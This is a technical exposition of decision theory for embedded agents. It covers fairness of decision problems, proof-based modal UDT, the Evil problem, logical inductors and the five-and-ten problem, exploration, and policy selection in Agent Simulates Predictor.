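No decision theory can do well on every possible problem. For example, a predictor could fine anyone who uses UDT. Any claim that one theory is the best must therefore be limited to a class of problems, usually the fair ones. According to Arbital's *Fair problem class*, a problem is fair if agents' payoffs depend only on their choices and policies, and not directly on their algorithms. A problem that pays $10 to anyone who chooses X is fair, but one that pays only those who choose X because it comes before Y in the alphabet is unfair.

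Newcomb's problem passes this test. The predictor responds to what the agent would take, regardless of its reasoning, so a causal decision theorist who took one box would probably get the million too.

"Depends on what the agent does" can mean that any two agents that take the same action get the same payoff (the narrow reading), or that any two agents with the same policy do (the broad reading). The problem with the red and blue rooms is unfair on the narrow reading and fair on the broad one. Suppose two agents both wake in the red room and press A. One gets $100 because it would have pressed B in the blue room, while the other gets nothing because it would have pressed A there too. If there is only one possible observation, the two readings are equivalent, because a policy is then just an action.

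Any embedding that takes only a policy as input describes a problem that is fair in the broad sense. UDT1.1 picks the best policy for any such embedding, but it has to know the embedding. An agent may be unable to work out the embedding of a fair problem, so UDT1.1's optimality when the embedding is known does not show that it is the best decision theory for fair problems.

### Agents that search for proofs

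One way to study this difficulty is to give the agent only its own source code and that of its environment, and let it prove what each choice leads to. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that works this way. The agent has a finite list of policies and a finite list of outcomes ranked from best to worst.

1. It takes the best outcome and goes through the policies in order. For each, it asks whether there is a proof that if the agent adopts this policy, this outcome results.
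2. It adopts the first policy for which there is such a proof.
3. If there is none, it moves to the next-best outcome and repeats the search.
4. If it gets to the end of the list without a proof, it adopts the first policy by default.

The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to describe how programs run. In the blackmail problem with the stolen original code, the outcomes are $0, −$100 million and −$150 million. The agent finds no proof that paying leads to $0. Without needing to be told where the researcher's copy is, it proves that refusing leads to $0, because the copy would also refuse, and so it refuses.

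No computer could run this procedure in full because it requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a proof exists even when no finite search would settle it. Soares and Fallenstein accept this, since they want to define the best choice rather than write a practical program.

Material conditionals, which are true whenever the antecedent is false, are a more serious danger. Take a program that always outputs "Low". PA proves that it does not output "Medium", so PA also proves that if it outputs "Medium", the best outcome results. A search used to advise this program might therefore recommend "Medium" for no good reason. An agent that runs the search on itself is partly protected, because it acts on the first proof it finds, which makes the antecedent true.

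### The optimality theorem for modal UDT

Fallenstein turned this protection into a theorem about modal UDT, a version of the agent written in provability logic. In this logic, □φ means that φ is provable in PA. The theorem adapts a result that Fallenstein, Soares and Kenny Easwaran had proved for agents with a limit on proof length. It uses these definitions:

- A universe is a finite list of sentences U₁, …, Uₙ, ranked from the best outcome to the worst, of which provably exactly one is true.
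- An agent is a finite list of sentences A₁, …, Aₘ, one for each action, of which provably exactly one is true.
- A decision problem P is a universe with a slot for an agent.
- A decision problem is provably extensional if provability logic proves (a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)) for agents a and b. In words, if two agents take the same action, they get the same outcome.

Provable extensionality is the narrow kind of fairness, with the extra requirement that the fairness be provable. The theorem is as follows.

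**For every provably extensional decision problem P, there is a true sentence φ of provability logic such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA + φ, gets the best outcome that any agent can get on P.**

For the proof, let f(i) be the outcome an agent gets if it takes action i. Extensionality ensures that each action has only one such outcome. Let φ be the complete list of facts of the form "the agent that always takes action i gets f(i)". Let j* be the best outcome on the list, and let i* be the first action that leads to it.

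1. PA + φ proves that if the agent takes i*, it gets j*. If the agent takes i*, it does the same as an agent that always takes i*. The sentence φ gives the outcome for that simpler agent, and provable extensionality carries it over.
2. The search finds no other proof before this one. Suppose it first found a proof that action i′ leads to outcome j′. The agent would then take i′. Since PA + φ proves only truths, it really would get j′. If j′ were better than j*, the agent would have beaten the best outcome available to any agent, which is impossible. If j′ were equal to j*, then i′ would be an earlier action leading to j*, and i* was the first.
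3. So the search stops at i*, and the agent gets j*.

Step 2 deals with the false "if" sentences. If the agent found a proof that a bad action leads to a wonderful outcome, it would take the action, and the outcome would then have to follow, so the proof can't mislead it.

An example shows why the agent may need φ as well as PA. Suppose action 1 leads to the good outcome if PA is consistent, and action 2 leads to it if PA is not. PA is consistent, so action 1 is better, but Gödel proved that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. An agent that uses PA alone therefore cannot prove that action 1 leads to the good outcome. It can prove that if it takes action 2, it gets the bad outcome. An inconsistent PA would prove everything, and the search would stop at once with action 1, so the agent can take action 2 only if PA is consistent, and then action 2 leads to the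 bad outcome. This is the first proof the search finds, so the agent takes action 2 and gets the bad outcome. If φ supplies the fact that PA is consistent, the agent proves that action 1 leads to the good outcome and takes it.

The theorem is limited because it allows a different sentence φ for each problem, and the φ used in the proof is a complete table of which action leads to which outcome. It is therefore trivial in much the same way as the result for UDT1.1, since an agent that is told the outcome of every action picks the best one. The theorem also shows that self-reference does no harm in these problems, because the agent still acts correctly on the true table even though it is part of the universe it reasons about and that universe may run copies of it.

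The word "provably" in the hypothesis also matters. In one problem with three outcomes, action 2 always leads to the middle outcome. Action 1 leads to the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it leads to the worst. PA proves no falsehoods, so every agent that takes action 1 gets the best outcome. Agents that take the same action therefore get the same outcome, but PA cannot prove this, because it cannot prove in general that what it proves is true.

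Modal UDT with PA takes action 2. One can use Löb's theorem, which is about sentences that refer to their own provability, to show that PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, then PA proves that it doesn't." So the agent concludes that action 1 leads to the worst outcome. This conclusion is true only as a material conditional with a false antecedent, and the agent never takes action 1, which would refute it. The protection in step 2 doesn't help, because the agent acts on proofs of good outcomes and this is a proof of a bad one.

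### The Evil problem

No single decision theory gets the best outcome on every fair problem, so the much stronger result with the quantifiers reversed is false. For any decision theory T with at least two actions to choose from, one can build a problem that computes what T would do on that same problem and compares this with the agent's action. The agent gets the second-best outcome if the two match and the best outcome if they differ. An agent that uses T always matches, while a simple program that always takes some other action gets the best outcome.

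This problem is provably extensional. What T would do is a fixed mathematical fact, so any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. The problem is also consistent with the theorem about modal UDT. If T is modal UDT with a particular φ, a version with a richer φ can include the fact about what T does, and so win. But the richer version has its own Evil problem.

In a version of the problem with money, an agent must take exactly one of two boxes, one blank and one shiny. A predictor has worked out which box a certain decision theory would take and has put $1,000 in the other. The shiny box is itself worth $10 to the agent.

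| | Predictor expected shiny | Predictor expected blank |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes shiny | $10 | $1,010 |
| Agent takes blank | $1,000 | $0 |

Suppose the predictor's target is a maximiser, an agent that substitutes each box into its embedding and takes the one with the higher value. The problem recurs many times. The predictor always computes the maximiser's choice correctly, while the maximiser can only estimate how likely it is to take each box. Let p be the probability that it takes the shiny one. The values of the two fixed choices are then

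E(shiny) = 10p + 1,010(1 − p) = 1,010 − 1,000p

E(blank) = 1,000p

If p is low, the shiny box looks better, so the maximiser takes it more often and p rises. If p is high, the blank box looks better and p falls. The two boxes look equally good when 1,010 − 1,000p = 1,000p, which gives p = 0.505. The maximiser therefore settles at a 50.5% chance of taking the shiny box, and it values each fixed choice at $505.

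The maximiser earns far less than that. The predictor always puts the $1,000 in the box the maximiser doesn't take, so the maximiser gets $10 when it takes the shiny box and nothing when it takes the blank one, an average of 0.505 × $10 = $5.05. If the predictor were still modelling the maximiser, an agent that always took the blank box would average $505, and so would one that always took the shiny box. Each would beat the maximiser by $499.95 a round.

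After every round, the maximiser can correctly calculate what the other box would have paid, which is always at least $1,000. Within each round, the same action always brings the same payoff. This kind of fairness therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent is optimal when it treats its environment as a function and picks the best input. The proof for UDT1.1 assumed that the function was fixed and known before the agent chose, but here the function contains the result of the maximiser's own calculation. If the maximiser knew for certain where the money was, it would take that box, and the predictor would have been wrong.

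Randomising doesn't solve the general problem. In a version with ten boxes, the predictor puts $1 million in the box that the target is least likely to take, and uses the lowest-numbered box if there is a tie. The target does best by taking each box with probability one tenth. The money is then in box 1, so the target finds it one time in ten, while any other agent that works this out finds it every time. Adding boxes can make the target's chance arbitrarily small.

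One reply is that a rival who wins by reasoning must first work out the target's choice, and so must think for longer than the target did. On this view, the rival's advantage is extra knowledge rather than greater wisdom. That seems right about such rivals, but it doesn't cover the program that always takes the blank box, which wins without any reasoning.

Another reply is that the comparison uses the wrong counterfactual. A different agent can win if it replaces the target while the predictor's model stays the same. But if we suppose that the target's own decision function had returned the other box, the prediction changes too, and the target still finds no money. An FDT agent that knows it is the target reasons in this second way, so it values the shiny box at $10 and the blank one at $0. It always takes the shiny box and earns $10 a round. This is the best it can do by FDT's own standard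 and is better than $5.05, but it is still far less than the rival wins.

An even simpler case has no hostile predictor. An agent and an opponent each choose left or right, and the agent earns 1 if their moves match and 0 otherwise. The opponent chooses independently, with the same probabilities as the agent. Always choosing left earns 1, and so does always choosing right. A maximiser that chooses at random between equally good options, with equal probability, matches the opponent half the time and earns 0.5 on average. It wrongly assumes that a mixture of two optimal choices is also optimal.

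### The regret-free condition

These examples suggest that fairness needs a stronger definition. One proposal comes from work on asymptotic decision theory, in which an agent learns which of several embeddings is true. Let m(E) be the action of a maximiser that optimises for the embedding E, and let 𝔼ₜ be what a logical inductor expects at step t. An embedding E is regret-free if, for every embedding F,

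lim inf [𝔼ₜ(Eₜ(m(E))) − 𝔼ₜ(Eₜ(m(F)))] ≥ 0 as t → ∞

Both terms measure performance in the same environment, E. The condition requires that, in the long run, an agent optimising for E expects to do at least as well in E as it would by optimising for another environment, F. Such an agent also expects to do at least as well as any fixed strategy, because for each strategy there is an F that rewards exactly that strategy.

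The Evil problem is not regret-free. Let F be a world in which the blank box always holds the money. An agent that mistook F for the real problem would take the blank box every round and average $505, while a maximiser that understood the real problem would get $5.05. The regret-free condition does allow a version in which the predictor models whichever agent is choosing. The agent's action then goes into both slots, so the shiny box is worth $10 and the blank box nothing. The maximiser takes the shiny box and has nothing to regret. Agents following any other decision theory also get either $10 or $0, so the problem no longer singles out any one theory.

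The condition's proposer still found it inadequate for general use. It tests only whether the maximiser has cause for regret, so it allows environments rigged against other agents. If the predictor puts the $1,000 in whichever box some rival theory would leave behind, the maximiser can learn where the money is and collect it. The problem then counts as regret-free, even though it is unfair to the rival just as the original was unfair to the maximiser.

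If we repair the definition of fairness by asking whether the agent under test would have done better by optimising for a different world, a problem can count as unfair just because the agent chooses badly. For example, an agent that always picks the option its embedding values least will take $5 over $10. It would have done better if it had been deluded about which was which, so the choice would count as unfair to that agent.

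## Counterfactuals learned from the agent's own record

An agent without an embedding can still learn from what happened when agents like it acted. To do so, it needs probabilities for statements such as "this program outputs 5", whose truth depends on computations it has not finished. Standard probability theory can't supply them, because it requires that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. For the same reason, a coherent reasoner that knew its own source code would already be certain of its action. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a weaker standard that a computer program can meet.

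### Prices for mathematical sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.5. The reasoner posts new prices every day, and Pₙ(φ) is its price for the sentence φ on day n. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. The reasoner's task is to assign good prices to sentences before the theorem prover reaches them.

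A trader is a program that uses the prices so far to set how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell that day. The value of its holdings depends on which sentences are true, so Garrabrant and colleagues value them under every assignment of truth values consistent with the sentences proved so far. A trader exploits the market if these valuations never fall below some fixed floor but rise without limit. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

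**No efficiently computable trader exploits the market.**

A trader is "efficiently computable" if the time it needs to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some power of n. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that satisfies the logical induction criterion.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The theorem prover proves the sentence on day 10. By day 9 the trader has paid $4.50 for shares that could still turn out to be worthless. From day 10 every share is worth $1, so the trader is $5 ahead on day 10 and $500 ahead on day 1,000. The trader never risks more than $4.50 and its gains grow without limit, so a market with these prices is not a logical inductor.

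A trader's orders must also vary continuously with the prices, because some sentences refer to their own price. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its price today is below 50 cents. Traders want to buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would balance their orders. With continuous orders, there is a price at which they neither buy nor sell, and a logical inductor's prices for a sequence of such sentences converge to 50 cents.

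Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that satisfies the criterion for any theorem prover. It is far too slow to use, and the guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes.

### What the prices come to reflect

If an efficient program could find a pattern that the prices didn't reflect, a trader could use the pattern to make money forever. Many useful properties follow from this argument.

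One property of logical inductors is timely learning. Suppose φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … are theorems, and a program can quickly write down the nth one, however long its proof is. Then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. For large enough n, the inductor is confident by day n that the program's nth output is 0, 1 or 2, perhaps long before anyone could finish running it.

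Logical inductors are also calibrated. Among the sentences that are each priced at about 0.8 on their own day, the proportion that are true converges to about 0.8 if it converges at all. It might not converge, for instance if true and false sentences come in longer and longer runs that no efficient program can predict, but even then it keeps returning to about 0.8.

An inductor also learns its own probabilities. If Pₙ(φₙ) is clearly between 0.3 and 0.4, the inductor assigns a probability close to 1 to the sentence "0.3 < Pₙ(φₙ) < 0.4". So when an agent that uses an inductor chooses an action, it knows how likely it considers each of its own actions.

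All these results concern sentences that turn out to be true or false. An agent also needs to know what would follow from a false sentence about its own action. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) say it is unclear whether logical inductors have good beliefs about such cases.

### Two agents built on a logical inductor

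Let Aₙ be the action of the nth agent in a sequence and Uₙ the utility it gets. Both are outputs of programs, so an inductor has expectations about them. LIEDT, which is evidential decision theory run on a logical inductor, chooses

argmaxₐ Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a)

where Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n. The causal variant, LICDT, chooses

argmaxₐ Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a, and the agent is exploring)

LICDT uses only the cases in which the agent explored, because they resemble a randomised trial. If the agent took an action at random, its usual reasons for taking that action can't explain what followed.

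The record consists of the actions and payoffs of the earlier agents in the sequence, so an agent can have a long record even if it chooses only once. Agent n faces its own copy of the problem with an inductor that has run for n days, and it cares only about its own payoff. The earlier agents are slightly simpler versions of it. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* imagines an agent with a brain of size 10¹⁰⁰⁰ that simulates one with a brain of size 10⁹⁹⁹ facing the same choice.

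Benson-Tilsen's proposal uses this record explicitly. Each trader receives a possible action as an extra input, and the agent runs a separate market for each action it might take. It picks the action whose market gives the highest expected utility. Agent n determines how much money each trader has by working out what agents 1 to n − 1 did and scoring the trader on what it predicted for those actions. These agents are "earlier" in a logical sense, since agent n can finish their calculations before it makes its own choice. A trader's predictions about actions that nobody took never affect its score, and Benson-Tilsen expects the scheme to suffer from false beliefs about those actions.

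### The five-and-ten problem

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, by Scott Garrabrant, shows how such a belief can last for ever. An agent chooses between 5 and 10, and its utility is its action divided by ten:

Uₙ = Aₙ / 10

Taking 5 is worth 0.5 and taking 10 is worth 1. The agent follows LIEDT without exploring, so it takes 5 if Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) is greater than Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10), and otherwise takes 10.

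With some logical inductors, the agent settles on 5, although one would expect it to settle on 10. In Garrabrant's construction, one trader starts with most of the money in the market and spends it on conditional contracts, which are bets that count only if some condition holds. A trader can build one from ordinary shares. To bet on X given C at price q, it buys one share in "C and X" and sells q shares in "C". If C is true, it gains 1 − q when X is true and loses q when X is false. If C is false, the shares are worthless and the bet has no effect.

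The wealthy trader proceeds as follows.

1. It bets until the market's expected utility given 5 is about 0.5 and its expected utility given 10 is about 0. Nobody else has enough money to move these figures.
2. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes 5.
3. It gets 0.5, as the bets about 5 predicted. The bets about 10 are void, because the agent did not take 10.
4. The trader has lost nothing, so it does the same the next day.

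A trader that correctly values 10 at 1 can't profit, because its bets are void too. The problem gets worse as the inductor learns to predict the agent. "The nth agent takes 5" is a theorem for every n, so by timely learning its probability tends to 1, and the probability that the agent takes 10 tends to zero. The expectation given 10 is then a ratio of two numbers that both tend to zero, and the criterion does not determine it.

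This is a spurious counterfactual, a false belief about an untaken action that persists because it stops the agent from taking that action. The agent can't correct the belief by thinking longer, and its record shows only that 5 yields 0.5.

The construction needs a trader with an unlikely amount of money. In a comment on Garrabrant's post, the researcher Sam Eisenstat says that the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse precisely, so people often have to consider this sort of worst case. He expects the problems they find this way to correspond to real ones, but calls this a difficult question.

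### The same failure in a search for proofs

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that makes a similar mistake without a market. It must take $5 or $10, and its utility is the amount it takes. It spends some time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

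Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0". By Löb's theorem, a system such as Peano arithmetic proves S if it proves "if S is provable, then S is true". The system does prove this conditional, by the following argument.

1. Suppose S is provable. An agent that searches for long enough finds the proof.
2. Since S promises 5 for taking 5 and 0 for taking 10, the agent takes the $5.
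3. It then gets 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is true as well, because it is a material conditional and the agent does not take 10.
4. So if S is provable, S is true.

By Löb's theorem, S is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

The result depends partly on the agent's design, since it takes the $10 unless a proof makes it take the $5. A different agent could go through proofs from shortest to longest and act on the first one that compares the two actions. In this simple world it would take the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But if we replace the world's program with an equivalent one that is harder to analyse, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly changes. Ordinary uncertainty doesn't reliably help either, because an agent that is only 95% sure it faces this problem can reason in the same way about the case where it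 does.

Both agents avoid 10 because of a belief, and avoiding 10 keeps that belief from being refuted. The proof-search agent accepts the false "if" sentence because it is provable. In the market, the belief depends on which traders have the money, so a different logical inductor could get the answer right.

Eisenstat points out that ideas about provability can repair Garrabrant's example. One such repair requires the inductor's prices to respect the basic rules of logic and gives every sentence that the theorem prover has already proved a probability of exactly 1. It is easy to prove that if the agent takes 10, its utility is 1, so the inductor must give "the agent takes 10 and its utility is not 1" a probability of zero. As long as the probability of taking 10 is above zero, the expected utility given 10 is then exactly 1, whatever the wealthy trader does. Eisenstat adds that this misses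 the purpose of the example. Logical inductors are meant for problems in which the agent doesn't have the computing power to prove what each action leads to, so there is no proof to constrain the prices and the agent has to generalise from experience.

### Exploration

Another remedy is to make the wealthy trader pay for its false bets. Garrabrant's exploring agent picks a small number ε and follows these rules:

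- If Pₙ(Aₙ = 5) < ε, take 5.
- If Pₙ(Aₙ = 10) < ε, take 10.
- Otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional expected utility.

The agent takes any action that it is too confident it won't take. This makes "the agent takes 10" behave like the sentence about its own price. Suppose the agent currently prefers 5. If the probability of 10 drops below ε, the agent takes 10, and traders who bought shares at that low price make money. If the probability rises well above ε, the agent takes 5, and traders who sold make money. Trading therefore keeps the probability close to ε, and because the inductor is calibrated, the agent takes 10 about that often. No efficient program can predict much better than this when the agent will take 10.

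Each time the agent takes 10, the wealthy trader loses nearly $1 on every contract it sold at a price close to zero. It eventually runs out of money. Market prices then reflect that taking 10 is worth 1, and from then on the agent takes 5 only when it explores.

The guarantee is that the *lower density* of taking 5, the worse action, is at most ε. The lower density is the lowest level that the running proportion of 5s keeps returning to, so the proportion could rise above ε for a while, but it would always come back down.

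The agent has to actually take the action it has been avoiding, and it isn't enough for the market to give that action some probability. Another commenter suggested giving extra money to traders who bet on every action, so that the market always gave each action a probability of at least ε. Eisenstat replied that this would not hurt the wealthy trader, because its contracts would still be void whenever the agent did not take 10.

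An agent can explore less and less over time, but the rate can't fall too quickly. *Density Zero Exploration*, which sets out an idea of Garrabrant's, starts with an agent that explores with probability 2⁻ⁿ on day n. These probabilities add up to 1, so a trader can expect to lose money on its false bets only about once, and if it is rich enough, it can suppress a good action forever. A probability of 1/n also shrinks to zero, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, and so do the losses of a trader that bets every day.

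That trader can still avoid bankruptcy by betting only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because the exploration probabilities on those days, 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, add up to only 2. If those are the days that matter most, the agent does badly on them. The solution is to give every efficiently computable set of days a positive weight, with the weights summing to 1. On the kth day of a set with weight w, the agent explores with a probability of at least w/k. The exploration probabilities then have an infinite sum on every such set, so a trader that can recognise the important days still goes bankrupt, while the overall rate of exploration tends to zero.

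### Objections to exploring

Even rare exploration is dangerous if some actions are irreversible. *Musings on Exploration* gives the examples of launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downwards when close to the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. An agent that keeps exploring forever will eventually do such things. The mathematics above leaves out this danger because each agent in the sequence has its own separate payoff, so no mistake carries over to the next round. One reply is that simpler agents do most of the exploring, so any given agent runs only a small risk. But the standard rule still requires infinitely many exploration steps across the sequence.

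Estimates are also less accurate for actions the agent rarely takes. A conditional expectation divides a quantity by the probability of the action, which magnifies any error in that quantity. If the agent takes an action 1% of the time, an error of 0.001 becomes 0.1.

A commenter on *An environment for studying counterfactuals* calls exploration a hack and argues that a good decision shouldn't require a trembling hand. An agent that hasn't finished thinking is already unsure what it will do, and the commenter thinks that uncertainty should be enough. Someone else objects that algorithms for repeated gambling problems nearly always explore. The reply is that those algorithms explore early to gain information for later rounds, whereas these agents may explore in a problem they face only once, just to make a conditional probability well defined. The distinction is fair, although a simpler agent's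 exploration does give later agents useful information.

### When exploration gives the wrong lesson

Garrabrant's next example keeps the same exploring agent and changes its utility to

Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 × Pₙ(Aₙ = 5)) / 1000

The agent gets a little more for taking 10 than for taking 5, and much more if the inductor expects it to take 5. An agent that always took 5 would get (5 + 100) / 1000 = 0.105, and one that always took 10 would get (10 + 0) / 1000 = 0.010, if each expected its own choice. This is essentially Newcomb's problem with a predictor who knows exactly as much as the agent does.

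With ε = 0.01, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Agent usually takes 5, P(5) = 0.99 | Agent usually takes 10, P(5) = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff if it takes 5 | 0.104 | 0.006 |
| Payoff if it takes 10 | 0.109 | 0.011 |

Suppose the agent starts out taking 5 nearly every time. When it explores, it takes 10 and gets 0.109 instead of 0.104, so it learns to prefer 10. As it takes 10 more often, the inductor assigns a higher probability to its taking 10, and the payoffs in the right-hand column come to apply. Now when it explores, it takes 5 and gets 0.006 instead of 0.011, which confirms its preference. It ends up with 0.011 a round when it could have had 0.104.

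The agent learns this because exploring doesn't change the prediction. The inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, so Pₙ(Aₙ = 5) is the same whichever action the agent takes that day. The agent also knows this number, since an inductor has accurate beliefs about its own prices. It treats the prediction as a constant and finds that choosing 10 always yields 0.005 more.

This mistake differs from a spurious counterfactual because every figure in the table is accurate, and further exploration would confirm it. The figures are for actions taken *unexpectedly*, but the agent is choosing what to do regularly, and the prediction will follow its regular behaviour. An embedding that also put the agent's action into the prediction would return 0.105 for 5 and 0.010 for 10.

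Evidential decision theory takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the usual calculation assumes that the agent's action is evidence about the prediction. LIEDT fails here because it already knows the prediction, so its action gives it no further evidence. If the predictor could foresee every action, including the exploratory ones, LIEDT and LICDT would both learn to take 5. How much the predictor knows therefore matters more here than whether the agent is evidential or causal. Such foresight can also hurt the agent, since LICDT pays up in XOR blackmail if the blackmailer can foresee even its exploratory payments.

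In another case, the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an imitator, a program of similar power that tries to predict the agent's move and copy it. Suppose the payoffs are those used earlier and both begin by cooperating. When the agent explores by defecting, the imitator fails to predict this and cooperates, so the agent gets 3 instead of 2. The agent learns to defect, the imitator learns to expect this, and both end up with 1. If the agent now explores by cooperating, it gets 0 because the imitator defects. At each stage, the agent correctly finds that its unpredictable moves have no effect on the imitator.

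In a more everyday example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent that explores applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read the agent's source code. Theft might benefit the agent if it is rare and unpredictable, because the interviewer can't foresee it or may see no point in punishing a single lapse. But an agent that learned from this to steal regularly would not get the job.

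### Agent Simulates Predictor

In the examples so far, the predictor is about as powerful as the agent, but in Agent Simulates Predictor the agent is more powerful, and this puts it at a disadvantage. *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* takes its description of the problem from the philosopher Gary Drescher and credits a formal model of it to Vladimir Slepnev.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) sets up a version of Newcomb's problem for logical inductors. On day n, the agent has an inductor that has run for n days, but the predictor has had time to run it only up to an earlier day, m. The predictor puts money in the opaque box in proportion to Pₘ(the agent takes one box). It still predicts well in the long run, because if the agent settles on one choice, the predictor eventually expects it. The agent, however, has enough time to run the predictor's whole calculation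 and work out what is in the box.

The predictor can't tell when the agent will explore, so exploring doesn't change what is in the opaque box. An exploring agent learns that taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more than taking one, so it takes both. The predictor learns to expect this and puts less and less in the opaque box, and the agent ends up with about $1,000 a round. An agent that predictably took one box would get about $1,000,000 a round.

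The proof-based version uses two sets of axioms, Peano arithmetic (PA) and the stronger set theory ZFC, which can prove that everything PA proves is true. The agent searches for proofs as modal UDT does, starting with the best payoff, $1,001,000, and working down.

Suppose first that the predictor searches all proofs in PA, and the agent searches proofs in ZFC up to some large length. The agent can prove that it takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. It can then prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000. It finds no proof of a higher payoff, so it takes one box and gets the million.

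If the two systems are swapped, the predictor searches for proofs in ZFC up to a fixed length, and the agent searches all proofs in PA. The agent can simulate the predictor's limited search and find out whether the box is full. If it is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000. If it is empty, the agent proves that taking both leads to $1,000. The agent takes both boxes in either case. The predictor can prove this, so it leaves the box empty.

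A commenter on that post notes that one could defend the agent's choice in the second case, because PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent and so the agent has no proof that the predictor is reliable. This defence is weaker for a logical inductor, which, given enough time, learns to trust stronger proof systems that keep giving correct answers. It can therefore be confident that the predictor is accurate and still take both boxes.

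### Exploring where others can see it

If the trouble is that nobody can predict exploration, the agent could explore predictably. *Predictable Exploration* finds two problems with this idea. First, if the agent's own inductor can tell when the agent will explore, the actions the agent won't take once again have a probability close to zero, and the expectations conditional on them may be undefined or wrong. Second, in the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent who can see that the agent is about to cooperate may defect, so the agent learns to defect.

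For the second problem, *Predictable Exploration* proposes trying out policies instead of single actions. One candidate is NicerBot, which estimates how likely the other player is to cooperate and cooperates with slightly higher probability. If the other player cooperates with probability x and NicerBot with probability x + ε, then under the payoffs used earlier, the other player's expected payoff is 1 + x + 2ε. This increases with x until NicerBot is certain to cooperate, so the other player does best to cooperate almost always. If the agent sometimes became NicerBot and other players could see this, the agent would find that they cooperated and could adopt the policy permanently.

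*Predictable Exploration* also describes the limits of this plan. LIEDT and LICDT would defect against NicerBot, because each would treat NicerBot's estimate of it as fixed. A cleverer opponent might deliberately defect until the agent tried an even more generous policy, and so teach the agent which policies to use.

The other problem is that the agent can foresee its own exploration. The solution is to explore at an early stage of the inductor. The early stage can't predict when the agent will explore, so its expectations are well defined. Other agents that run their inductors for longer can predict the exploration, so they respond to what the agent is about to do.

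But the agent runs its own inductor for longer too. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* observes that the later stages have determined whether the agent is exploring, so they again assign zero probability to the actions it won't take. To isolate this difficulty, the paper describes a test problem in which the agent starts with accurate probabilities and receives an observation that may reveal whether it will explore. An agent that ignores the observation can condition on each action and does fairly well, but it loses any other information the observation contains. An agent that uses the observation may no longer be able to condition on some of its actions.

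*Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* (2018) borrowed an idea from differential privacy, which adds noise to statistics so that they reveal almost nothing about any one person's record. The analogy is appealing because the later stages go wrong by learning one fact too many, but the proposal's author found major flaws in it.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* takes counterfactuals only from the inductor's early beliefs. The agent first runs the inductor for a short time, f(n) days, and chooses a policy by conditioning these early beliefs on each option, with exploration to keep the comparison reliable. It then runs the inductor for the full n days, only to gain information, and the policy determines how to act on that information.

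This works in Agent Simulates Predictor if f(n) is small enough for the predictor to simulate the choice of policy. The early stage learns from the record that agents that adopted "take one box" found money in the opaque box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take one box, the agent can gain nearly $50 more a round on average by taking one box just over 95% of the time and both boxes otherwise.

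The agent must choose f so that the early stage has sensible beliefs but does not yet know the predictor's move. A slower-growing f lets the agent handle weaker predictors, but the agent then takes longer to learn and relies on cruder beliefs. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* offers no principled way to choose f and calls the method "just a dirty trick". It suggests that each stage of the inductor gives its own account of how outcomes depend on the agent's choice, and that none of them is the correct one.

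## What learning agents can be guaranteed

An agent that learns from its own record sees only the payoffs of the actions it takes, so the theorems about such agents don't guarantee the best policy. Some give a lower bound on the agent's average reward. Others show that the agent has no reason to replace its own decision rule, or that its predictions converge to the truth. All of them need an assumption that connects what the agent expects from an action with what happens when it takes that action.

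### Hypotheses that keep their promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) defines no payoffs for actions the agent doesn't take. The agent faces a sequence of decision problems, each a finite set of options. In round t it picks one option and gets a reward rₜ between 0 and 1.

Along with its choice, the agent states an estimate eₜ of the reward it is about to get. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward hₜ for taking it. If hₜ is greater than eₜ, the agent counts as rejecting the hypothesis in that round. A boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) satisfies two conditions:

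- It does not overestimate. In the long run, the average of eₜ − rₜ is at most zero.
- It covers every hypothesis on its list. Either it rejects the hypothesis only finitely often, or it has a set of test rounds, in which it took the recommended option, and the total of rₜ − hₜ over those rounds falls without limit as the rejections go on.

So the agent may go on turning down an attractive promise only if it keeps testing the promise and the promise keeps failing.

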